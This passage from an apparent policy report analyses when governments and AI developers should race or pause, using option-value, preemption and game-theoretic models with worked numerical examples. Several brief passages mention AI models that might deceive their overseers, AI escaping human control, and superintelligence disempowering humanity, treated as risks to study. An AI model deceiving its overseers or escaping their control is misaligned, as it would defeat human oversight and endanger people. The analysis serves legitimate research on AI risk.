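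The payoff of −50 assumes that the rival can develop the technology safely. But the government may hold and still be harmed by a disaster the rival causes. If the rival faces the same hazard the government would have faced, the payoff from a lost lead is −50 in the benign state and −200 in the hazardous one, for an average of −95. Holding is then worth 63 − 158*q*, and the limit on *q* falls to about 0.34.

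The limit also moves with the probability of hazard.

| Probability of hazard | Limit on *q* if the rival is safe | Limit on *q* if the rival runs the same hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Race at any *q* | Race at any *q* |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 0.6 | Hold at any *q* | 0.66 |

The rival's own safety hardly matters unless the hazard is large. At a hazard of 0.6, racing now is worth −80. If the rival is safe, losing the lead is worth −50, so the government should hold even if it is certain to lose the lead. If the rival would run the same hazard, losing the lead is worth −140, and holding is right only if *q* is below 0.66.

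*q* is the chance of losing the lead multiplied by the chance of never regaining it once lost, and people who argue about *q* often treat these as one question. Suppose a pause has a 60 percent chance of losing the lead. If a lost lead is permanent half the time, *q* is 0.30, and the government should hold whether or not the rival is safe. If it is permanent nine times in ten, *q* is 0.54, and the government should race whether or not the rival is safe. Two advisers who agree on how likely a rival is to catch up could therefore give opposite advice because they disagree on how likely a lost lead is to be permanent.

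Evidence about how fast rivals move and how quickly those who fall behind can catch up bears on both chances. But past recoveries are an imperfect guide, because recursive self-improvement could make a future lead much harder to close than any so far.

Advocates of racing may prove that a lost lead can never be regained, and advocates of restraint may prove that extinction is permanent, but each proof settles only one of the quantities that matter. To compare the two dangers, a government also needs to know how likely each one is, how large the loss would be, and how long it would last.

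The size of the losses alone can reverse the answer, so someone who enlarges only one of the two dangers can get either result. If permanently losing the lead to a safe rival is worth −500 instead of −50, the limit on *q* falls from 0.47 to about 0.09, and even a small risk to the lead justifies racing. But if the disaster is also ten times as bad, at −2,000, racing now is worth −530, which is worse than losing the lead. The government should then hold even if it is sure to lose the lead.

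The duration of a lost lead matters because even a temporary loss may do the government harm. In the case where *q* is 0.30, the rival is safe and permanent loss is worth −50, there is also a 30 percent chance that the government loses the lead only temporarily. If a temporary loss is worth −20, holding is worth about 23, compared with 10 for racing. Racing becomes the better choice only if a temporary loss is worth less than about −64.

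The example also assumes that racing is certain to keep the lead. If a racer still had a one-in-five chance of losing it, with the same payoff of −50, racing now would be worth −2 and the limit on *q* would rise from 0.47 to about 0.58. The limit rises because the risk of losing the lead counts against holding only to the extent that racing would reduce it.

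## Whether waiting or building produces the information

The calculations so far assume that a government that holds will learn whether the technology is hazardous before it has to choose again. Holding has quasi-option value only if the government gets that information in time, which depends on where information about advanced AI comes from and whether anyone can get it without building the systems.

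### Exploratory wells and wild plants

Fisher and Hanemann distinguished independent learning, which is possible whether or not anyone takes the irreversible step, from dependent learning, which requires taking at least part of that step.

An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to learn whether the rock off the California coast holds enough oil to sell, so its learning is dependent on development. Biologists' learning about wild plants is independent, because they can study the plants without anyone clearing the land. Fisher and Hanemann thought the plants were the more typical case, because disputes about preservation were usually about what development would destroy. But they conceded to Freeman that if only development can produce the information, the case for some development is stronger.

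How much to develop is a separate question. Freeman assumed that any amount of development would reveal everything. Fisher and Hanemann replied that the right policy depends on how quickly the returns from further development diminish.

Suppose, in the base example, that only building reveals whether the technology is hazardous, but that a trial at 5 percent of full scale is enough. If gains and losses are proportional to scale, the trial earns 0.5 on average and the government keeps 95 percent of an option worth 63, for a total of about 60, compared with 10 from racing at full scale. But if a hazardous system does its full damage of 200 even in a small trial, the trial is worth only about 3, and the government would do better to race. Dependent learning therefore justifies small experiments only when their dangers are also small. An exploratory well meets this condition because it can't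 drain the whole field, but an AI trial may not, because a single sufficiently capable system might do unlimited harm.

### What weaker systems can show

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the main reason to think that learning about AI depends on building it. Until developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), safety researchers can study only its precursors. They can work out theories and try methods that seem likely to scale, but they don't know which algorithms and architectures the final system will use. They also can't find out whether a stronger model would deceive its overseers by testing one that is too weak to do so.

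Some harms depend on how millions of people respond to a technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) uses schools as an example. Generative AI may discourage students by making them harder to assess, but over a longer period it may also give them personal tuition. A laboratory study could detect the first effect but miss the second.

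But researchers can already test existing models for dangerous abilities, examine their internal workings (interpretability) and try out ways of giving them the goals their developers intend (alignment). Carlsmith thinks restraint should mainly make time for alignment research on actual AI systems, much of it done by AI systems themselves. Some advocates of a complete halt disagree, because they expect little from such research while developers keep to the present approach, or because they fear it will lead to more capable AI. Some would use the time to enhance human researchers instead. Carlsmith answers that even enhanced researchers might eventually have to work on actual AI systems, which would bring back the same problem.

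Part of this disagreement comes from treating "building" as one step, when a developer trains a model, tests it internally and then releases it. Researchers can still study a finished model if governments stop only its release, but stopping training leaves them no new model to study. The harms in Gans's school example appear only after release, but researchers might discover before release whether a model would deceive its overseers, provided the model is safe to keep and test.

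### Adoption while the danger is unknown

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster that damages every industry using it, and some of those industries will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it more likely that none is coming. In the model, industries should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where it could do the least damage.

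In one example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 percent. Such a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average and cost an industry between one and five times its output, and half of the industries using the new technology could not switch back to the old one. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years.

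If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for adopting a better technology more slowly. A more powerful technology does more damage in a disaster, and faster growth puts more of its benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses relatively little. Private firms would adopt it too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

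The model assumes that learning does not depend on adoption, so a society that has adopted nothing learns as fast as one that has adopted everything. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread. They also acknowledge that society might learn more by adopting early, which could justify experiments in a few industries.

Gans reversed the assumption in a two-period model where regulators discover harm only if people use the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 1 per period and has a 60 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it also does harm of 2 per period. Full adoption then loses 0.2 on average in the first period. But it also reveals whether the technology is harmful, and regulators who continue only if it is harmless can expect to gain 0.4 in the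 second period. They should therefore adopt it, although regulators who expected to learn nothing should refuse.

That reasoning relies on being able to withdraw the technology. If adoption is irreversible, regulators should often choose something in between. With a 40 percent chance of harm and the same payoffs, regulators who couldn't learn would adopt fully, while those who could learn should adopt at three-quarters of full scale. With a 52 percent chance, the first group would adopt nothing and the second should adopt at just under half scale. (Some formulas in the January 2024 version contain slips of algebra, so these figures come from solving the model's payoffs directly.)

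Gans compares each case with what regulators would do if they could learn nothing. Regulators are optimistic if they would adopt the technology in that situation and pessimistic if they would not.

| How regulators learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From real use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, pessimists may adopt sooner |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists slow down, pessimists do not change |

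Gans was thinking mainly of lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a society can survive and respond to. His argument does not apply to a disaster that kills or disempowers everyone, because nobody could use the information afterwards. In his 2024 opinion piece *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he recommended small experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit the damage.

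### A threshold nobody can see

Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, drew a different lesson from years without a catastrophe. In their model, pollution builds up towards a tipping point whose location is unknown. Crossing it has no visible effect, but from then on a catastrophe may happen at any time. The longer a society goes without one, the more confident it becomes that the tipping point is still ahead. It should then pollute less, because it can probably still avoid crossing that point.

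In one example, a society is initially 90 percent sure that it has already crossed the tipping point. At first it pollutes almost as much as it would if the future didn't matter, and about three times as much as a society that knows the tipping point is ahead. It cuts back the longer it survives, and after about five periods it is more cautious than the other society.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society relaxes after the same good news because it was unsure whether any danger existed, whereas in Guillouet and Martimort's, society knows that the danger exists but not where it begins. People who doubt that AI can cause a catastrophe at all can reasonably take comfort from each safe generation of AI models, but those who think some unknown level of capability is dangerous have less reason to relax.

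Speed also affects how informative survival is. Guillouet and Martimort point out that if pollution has risen sharply recently, survival provides almost no information, because a catastrophe has hardly had time to happen. Similarly, a developer that has just made a large jump in capability learns little from a month without incident.

### Measuring a risk and reducing it

Safety research can improve a decision by revealing how dangerous a system is, as a test may do, or by making the system safer, as a better training method may do. Either can happen without the other. Quasi-option value includes only the gain from information.

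Suppose the government in the base example holds and learns nothing, but researchers meanwhile cut the probability of hazard from 0.3 to 0.2. Racing later is then worth 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 210 = 30, compared with 10 for racing now. The gain is all simple option value, because it doesn't depend on the government learning anything. Cutting the probability to anything below about 0.27 would justify the delay. Advocates of restraint who expect researchers to make AI safer therefore don't also have to show that anyone will find out how dangerous it was.

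In one version of his analysis, Bostrom models safety work and testing separately. Researchers gradually make a system safer and occasionally test it, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk of catastrophe. A system with a 10 percent risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20 percent risk passes eight times in ten, so a single pass hardly distinguishes them. Such tests are mainly good for identifying very dangerous systems. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it fails, rather than to set a launch date in advance. Bostrom notes that this helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

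### How long to wait

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who can expect to live about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence goes well, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it at once with a probability *x* of killing everyone then raises average life expectancy if

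(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. This threshold compares launching now with never launching. It does not mean that people should launch at a risk of 96 percent if waiting would make the launch safer. It also depends heavily on the prize. If success added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33 percent.

To find the best time to launch, Bostrom lets the risk start at *p*₀ and decline at a continuous rate *r*. The death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 a year before a successful launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 afterwards. The best delay is

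*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no delay if this is negative. It gives the following results.

| Yearly fall in risk, as a share of the remaining risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
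| 99% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favor an early launch. If progress is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls. If it is very fast, a short wait removes most of the risk. The best delay is longest at intermediate rates of progress, where each further year still reduces the risk enough to justify the deaths during the wait. The results are sensitive to how much people care about the future. With an initial risk of 50 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, discounting future years of life at 3 percent changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch now.

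Safety progress need not be steady, either. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once developers have a system that is ready to deploy, because researchers can then study the system itself and use its abilities in their work. He assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. On these assumptions, it is often best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. However, no experiment has measured the windfall. The plan also requires that a finished system be safe to hold and study. If the danger comes from developing the technology, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the harm may occur before the pause begins.

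Carlsmith is more favorable to delay. About 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year, and he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent a year. He argues that even if safe superintelligence would end both kinds of loss, waiting is worthwhile if each year of it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks developers could easily achieve this for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

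Much of the gap between the two comes from the yearly loss from waiting. In Bostrom's formula, another year's delay is worthwhile if the risk falls by more than *m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁, where *P* is the current risk. At a risk of 20 percent, that is 1.9 percentage points. But his constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year is more than three times the actual rate, because he spreads deaths evenly over 40 years when they mostly come late in life. With the actual rate, a fall of about 0.5 points is enough. The next table applies the same formula to an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year.

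| Yearly loss from waiting | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of people die (Bostrom) | 8 months | 19% |
| 0.75% of people die (the actual rate) | 11 years | 6% |
| 0.1% risk of another existential catastrophe | 29 years | 1% |

The 11-year figure is somewhat too high because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age. The 29-year figure applies to someone who cares only about whether humanity survives, and it assumes that superintelligence would end all other existential risks. Both figures also depend on safety research keeping up its pace for a decade or more, but Bostrom expects it to slow well before then.

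The last row bears on a moral dispute. Carlsmith calls it a "morally glaring omission" to leave future people out of a decision that could end humanity. Bostrom leaves the perspective that includes them for later work, but he does not argue that they count for nothing. He cites his 2003 paper, which showed that even very long delays could in theory be best for humanity if they reduced existential risk.

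Taking future generations into account usually justifies waiting longer, but not waiting until AGI is certain to be safe. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that launching at a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors should accept even more risk. Carlsmith likewise criticizes advocates of restraint who would demand something like a formal proof of safety, because other dangers continue during a pause. These dangers may even grow, for example if weaker AI helps more people make biological weapons.

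### A signal that is sometimes wrong

The base example gave the government a perfect answer, which no test of an AI system is likely to provide. Suppose instead that a government that holds receives a signal that is correct with probability *s*, whether the technology is benign or hazardous. It races if the signal is reassuring and stays out if it is alarming. Holding is then worth

0.7 × *s* × 90 − 0.3 × (1 − *s*) × 210 = 63(2*s* − 1).

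Holding is worth 63 with a perfect signal, as before, and 0 with a signal no better than a coin toss. Racing now is worth 10, so holding is better if *s* exceeds about 0.58. Even a rather inaccurate test is enough to justify holding, because the expected gain from racing now is small at a hazard of 0.3.

At *s* = 0.75, a reassuring signal lowers the probability of hazard from 30 to 12.5 percent, and an alarming one raises it to about 56 percent. Holding is worth 31.5, half its value with perfect information, so the government can accept less risk to its lead. If *q* is again the chance that holding loses the lead permanently, at a payoff of −50, holding is worth 31.5 − 81.5*q* and beats racing only if *q* is below about 0.26.

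| Accuracy of the signal | Value of holding if the lead is safe | Limit on *q* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12.6 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 31.5 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 50.4 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 63 | 0.47 |

These limits assume that the rival can develop the technology safely. If the rival faces the same hazard, the limit at *s* = 0.75 falls to about 0.17.

A longer pause may improve the signal, but it also gives a rival more time. Suppose a short pause yields a signal with an accuracy of 0.75 and carries a 10 percent chance of permanently losing the lead to a safe rival, while a long pause yields 0.9 and carries a 40 percent chance. The short pause is then worth about 23. The long one is worth about 10, which is no more than racing now is worth, even if the extra time has no other drawback.

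## How a rival changes the value of waiting

So far, this report has treated the chance of losing the lead by waiting as fixed. In a race, that chance depends on a rival that is making the same calculation and may act early because it expects the other side to. Economists use the term preemption for acting sooner than one otherwise would to stop a rival from acting first.

### Two firms and one patent

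Suppose two firms can buy the same asset, whose value is uncertain, and the first to buy gets all of it. A firm with no rival would wait until the purchase was comfortably profitable. With a rival, each firm wants to buy just before the other does, so one of them buys as soon as there is any profit, and waiting no longer has value.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that the threat of preemption leaves two competing firms equally well off. If adopting first were more profitable, the other firm would have adopted slightly sooner. They also found that both firms can adopt late if the gain from preemption is small enough.

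*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) adds uncertainty about the prize. Two firms can each spend unrecoverable money on research towards the same patent, whose value changes randomly. Discovery comes at an unpredictable time, so the firm that invests first gains only a head start. Its investment also makes waiting less attractive to the other firm, which may respond by investing sooner. A firm that foresees this may prefer not to start the race. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone breaks away near the end.

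Suppose the research costs 10 and has a 2 percent chance of success each year, the interest rate is 4 percent, and the patent's value is as likely to fall as to rise. Weeds's formulas give the results below. Volatility measures how much the patent's value varies from year to year.

| Volatility | Patent value at which research breaks even | A firm without a rival invests at | Two rivals invest at |
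|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 | 60 | 43 and 71 |
| 40% | 30 | 112 | 149, both together |

At the lower volatility, fear of the rival cuts the margin that a lone firm would wait for by more than half. At the higher volatility, both firms wait even longer than a lone firm would. An early race is still possible, but both firms do better by waiting, and Weeds expects them to wait.

The incentive to preempt a rival gets stronger as research gets faster. If discovery followed investment immediately, the first firm would invest as soon as the patent covered its costs. The speed of recursive self-improvement therefore matters for AI, because a short head start is worth much more if it quickly becomes decisive.

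### A catastrophe that falls on both sides

A firm that fails in Weeds's model loses only its own money. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a revision of *The Suicide Region*, considers a failure that ruins the rival too. Two countries can each deploy AGI. Deployment costs *I* and is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the prize is worth *V*, and the country that comes second gets a share *S* of it. If it is not, each country suffers a loss of *D*, no matter which of them deployed. The leader's expected payoff is

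*L* = (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,

and the follower's is

*F* = *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

*L* − *F* = (1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I*.

Leading is therefore better than following whenever the prize exceeds

*V*ₚ = *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π],

however terrible the catastrophe would be. But deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if the prize exceeds

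*V*ₛ = [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)π].

Suppose the cost is 10, the chance of safety is 0.5, the loss from a catastrophe is 200, and second place earns nothing. Preemption then starts at a prize of 20, but deployment is worthwhile only above 220. At a prize of 100, the leader's expected payoff is −60 and the follower's is −100, so each country would rather lead, even though both would get 0 if neither deployed. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Making the catastrophe ten times worse raises the upper threshold to 2,020 but leaves the lower one at 20.

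The region exists if *V*ₚ is below *V*ₛ. For any *S* below one-half, this works out as

*D* > *IS*/[(1 − 2*S*)(1 − π)].

(Tan's paper prints a different condition, which contains *V* and does not follow from the two thresholds.) If second place is worth nothing, the right-hand side is 0 and any catastrophe creates the region. If second place brings 40 percent of the prize, the catastrophe has to be worse than 40.

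Tan proposes closing the region by sharing the prize or by making the leader alone liable for a failure. With the numbers above, sharing would require giving the second-place country about 48 percent of the prize. Under liability, the leader would have to stand to lose a further 400, twice *D*. That would raise the preemption threshold to 420, the point at which deployment benefits the two countries combined. Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that a smaller sum would still narrow the region.

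### Whether the rival would go ahead

The catastrophe cancels out only because Tan assumes that if one country waits, the other deploys. It doesn't cancel out in his comparison with nuclear weapons, because a state that holds back from a first strike can expect peace to continue. The worse a nuclear war would be, the larger the gain the state needs before it strikes. With the same numbers, the required gain is 220.

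Between these extremes, the rival may or may not wait. Let *w* be the chance that it does, and let the payoff be 0 if both wait. A country that waits then expects to lose only (1 − *w*)(1 − π)*D*, and if second place is worth nothing, it should deploy only if the prize exceeds

[*I* + *w*(1 − π)*D*]/π.

Tan does not make this calculation, but it uses his payoffs.

| Chance that the rival also waits | Threshold if *D* = 200 | Threshold if *D* = 2,000 |
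|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 1,020 |
| 1 | 220 | 2,020 |

The size of the catastrophe matters again if there is any chance that the rival will wait. If both sides believe the catastrophe would be extreme, even a 10 percent chance that the other will wait is a strong reason to hold back. The thresholds would be higher still if both sides waiting were worth more than 0, for example because safety research progressed in the meantime.

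This also weakens Tan's claim that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that alerts everyone to the danger, would not slow the race. The claim holds if the rival is certain to deploy. But if the rival has an even chance of waiting, a warning that doubles *D* from 200 to 400 raises the threshold from 120 to 220.

The older work on preemption, though, gives a reason to expect the rival to deploy. Suppose both countries expect the prize to grow to 220. Whoever deploys at that point breaks even, and the other loses 100. Each would rather deploy at 219, at an expected loss of 0.5, than risk coming second. Each can foresee this too, so it would rather deploy at 218, and so on down to 20, where the expected loss is 100 whether a country leads or follows. This argument is weaker if the prize may never reach 220, or if the two countries expect to have agreed on how to share it by then.

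Tan accepts that a leader can safely wait if it can confirm that its rival cannot deploy for a long time. The leader is then in effect using up its lead, and the danger returns as the rival gets closer to deployment.

Developers who trust themselves more than their rivals have a further reason to hurry, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". Suppose a developer thinks its own AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent. If the rival is certain to deploy, the threshold for deploying falls from 20 to −20, so the developer should deploy even if there is no prize. If the rival has an even chance of waiting, the threshold falls only from 120 to 100. Both developers may think they are the safer one, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

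### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, describes the popular argument that "we" must build AGI because otherwise "they" will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. In a stag hunt, each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to. The hunters catch a stag if they all cooperate, but a hunter who expects the others to wander off does better to chase a hare.

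*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows when each description fits. In its model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. One of them is certain to build AGI first, which is worth *A* to it and *B* to the other. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Both countries lose *c* if either accelerates.

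Against a slow rival, accelerating raises a country's expected share of the prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and brings on the cost *c*. Mutual restraint is therefore stable if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) < *c*.

For example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 0.2, so that accelerating gains 24. If *c* is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If *c* is 40, neither country wants to accelerate as long as the other holds back. But mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will suffer *c* whatever it does, so *c* cancels out of its decision, as in Tan's model. A country that is unsure what its rival will do should hold back if *c* multiplied by the chance that the rival holds back exceeds 24. When *c* is 40, that chance must be above 60 percent.

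Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe countries that can still choose whether to race, whereas he describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. They therefore disagree largely about *w*. A race in progress may well lower *w*, but the payoffs alone do not make it zero.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives. Restraint can then be stable even when *c* is only 10, provided that it has a higher payoff than accelerating in the rounds before AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, the payoff from restraint has to be at least 1.6 higher per round. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to be at least 14 higher, so restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. Restraint may not have the higher payoff, though, since a country that accelerates may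 also get better products sooner.

A country can also punish a rival for accelerating by permanently accelerating itself. This helps only if the country notices that its rival has accelerated and enough rounds are likely to remain for the punishment to hurt. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND study, also concludes that accumulating existential risks could create the conditions for cooperation.

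In this model, both countries still develop AGI under "restraint", but at a baseline pace. Carlsmith gives an example in which holding back makes more of a difference. If your country builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50 percent, and otherwise your country dominates the world. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 percent, and otherwise the rival dominates. If neither rushes, the eventual risk of extinction is 10 percent, and the political outcome is somewhere in between.

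If the rival is going to rush, your country has good reason to rush too, because coming first means a lower risk and a better world. If the rival is not going to rush, your country's rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Whether the political gain is worth that added risk depends on values, which Carlsmith leaves open. Suppose a world led by your country is worth 1, one led by the rival 0.5, a shared one 0.75, and extinction 0. Suppose also that if both countries rush, each has an even chance of being first.

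| Your country | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Rushes | 0.50 | 0.35 |

This is a stag hunt, and your country should hold back if it thinks the rival is at least 46 percent likely to hold back too. But if a world led by the rival is worth less than about 0.11, and a shared world is still worth halfway between that and a world led by your country, your country should rush regardless of what the rival does. The case for mutual restraint therefore depends on each government thinking that extinction would be much worse than losing to the other.

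Hassabis said at Davos that he would support a pause if every other company joined, as one would expect of a player in a stag hunt. Carlsmith warns that some actors may not be in a stag hunt, because those who do not believe that AI could escape human control may rush regardless, and may not even want an agreement under which everyone slows down. He also points out that expectations can be self-fulfilling. A government that announces its rival will certainly defect gives the rival a reason to defect.

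### How far a race goes

In these games, each side decides based on what it expects the other to do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two firms can also watch each other and respond. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the technology advances at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had never started, but no further than the point where a firm would stop even if it believed its rival was about to stop.

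Before that upper limit, a little more progress raises a firm's profits by a larger proportion than the risk of disaster lowers their expected value. Past it, each firm would rather stop if the other does too. A firm that stops there can count on its rival to stop as well, because the rival will see it stop and will gain nothing by continuing alone.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the risk of disaster rises as the technology improves. If the firms split the market evenly whatever they do, they stop when the accumulated chance of disaster reaches 22 percent. If customers favor the more advanced firm, the two limits correspond to chances of 44 and 78 percent, and in the computed equilibrium both firms continue to the upper limit. Competition can therefore more than triple the risk even when both firms are rational and can see everything.

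In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a more dangerous technology shortens the race, whereas in Tan's it makes no difference to when countries deploy. Fudenberg and Koh's firms respond to danger because each knows that if it stops, the other will too. But the result also depends on the danger ending when development does. Fudenberg and Koh note that if existing systems remained dangerous after everyone had stopped, a uniformly higher risk would prolong the race, because firms that may soon lose everything have less to protect.

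### Slow news and low trust

If a firm stops before its rival knows about it, its technology stands still, the rival takes its customers, and the rival's progress may still cause a disaster that ruins both. If the rival takes long enough to find out, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Koh's main example doesn't specify a unit of time. If one unit is two years, continued racing leads to disaster after two years on average, and firms discount future profits at 5 percent a year. Racing forever is then an equilibrium only if the average detection lag is longer than 30 years. If the technology were somewhat safer, with disaster after 3.3 years on average, the lag would have to exceed 14 years. With shorter lags, both firms eventually stop, but each wants the other to stop first, so they may race past the point where they would have stopped if detection were instant.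 When detection is fast, the average overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the lag.

These limits are generous because they assume each firm is certain that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival may be a "crazy" type that never stops. With an average lag of four years, the example has three zones of trust.

| Chance each firm gives the other of being rational | What happens |
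|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both firms always race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Rational firms may all stop at once, or may all race until disaster |
| Above about 17% | Rational firms can stop at once, and a race to disaster becomes less likely as trust rises |

In the middle zone, neither firm will stop first, but both will stop on an agreed date if each expects the other to. In the top zone, a firm may be willing to stop first. If each firm thinks the other is 50 percent likely to be rational, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4 percent.

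Faster detection can at first do harm. Suppose each firm thinks the other has about an 8 percent chance of being rational. If the average detection lag is longer than 4.7 years, rational firms can agree to stop together. If it is between 1.1 and 4.7 years, they cannot, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below 1.1 years, cooperation becomes possible again.

A firm can break an agreement to stop by racing on until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. When news is slow, this is dangerous, because the firm risks disaster for years while it waits for confirmation. Faster news makes the delay less dangerous, so each firm prefers to wait for the other to stop first, and neither does. Once news is faster still, a firm can be willing to stop first, because a rational rival will soon see that it has stopped and do the same.

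In this example, faster detection can make disaster certain only if each firm puts the chance that the other is rational between about 7 and 12 percent. At higher levels of trust, fast enough detection also rules out a joint stop, but at that speed a firm is willing to stop first and a rational rival will follow. The danger is therefore greatest for rivals who barely trust each other and whose verification is fast enough to rule out a joint stop but too slow to make either willing to stop first. Even instant detection does not fully replace trust. If each firm puts the chance that the other is rational at 8 percent, instant detection guarantees only that two rational firms will race forever no more than about 30 percent of the time.

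### If a firm can start again

Fudenberg and Koh say that the upper limit on the race would no longer hold if firms could restart, because their proof assumes that firms stop permanently. The threat to resume could keep a race going past that limit. It could also allow firms to stop earlier, since each firm would know that breaking the agreement would lead its rival to resume racing. They have not yet worked out which to expect.

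Being able to restart makes it less risky to stop first. A leader whose lead is longer than the detection lag could stop, see whether its rival followed, and resume still ahead if the rival did not. The leader would lose some time but stay in front, so it would need less trust to try. A laggard would fall further behind while it waited. The rival also learns less from a stop that may be temporary. It has to keep watching for a restart, and if it notices one late, it can lose ground even though both sides did stop.

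## The argument that racing closes off safe paths

Advocates of restraint argue that a race uses up options that a pause would preserve. Their argument rests on four claims:

1. Racing brings forward steps whose worst outcomes nobody can undo.
2. Even without a catastrophe, racing closes routes to safety, such as a treaty that inspectors could check.
3. These losses are harder to reverse than anything restraint gives up.
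4. Governments and companies would have used the safe routes if they had stayed open.

A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, someone may believe that superintelligence could be fatal but doubt that any government would have signed the treaty.

### Dangerous steps taken sooner

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They think humanity could probably survive mass unemployment, AI-assisted cyberattacks and even wars over AI, but not a system capable enough to disempower it permanently. Many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent, which Scher and colleagues consider far too high.

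Taking a dangerous step sooner is worse only if people would have used the extra time to learn how hazardous the technology is or to make it safer. Otherwise, racing means taking the same risk earlier.

Critics object that all large changes are irreversible in some sense, so a rule of delaying irreversible changes would have delayed the industrial revolution. Defenders of the rule answer that people at the time could not have used the information gained by waiting, and that a good outcome doesn't prove the gamble was wise beforehand. In Arrow and Fisher's theory, irreversibility alone does not justify delay. Delaying the industrial revolution would have kept generations poor, and hardly anyone could have studied its dangers in advance. The objection therefore succeeds against people who cite only irreversibility, but not against those who also argue that AI could be fatal and that a delay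 would teach us something.

Others object that AI will not become dangerous all at once. Systems about as capable as people may exist for several years before much more capable ones, and researchers could study them, use them for safety work and correct mistakes. OpenAI made such a correction in August 2026, when it slowed the release of its Astra model because of potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, the company announced that it would soon release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

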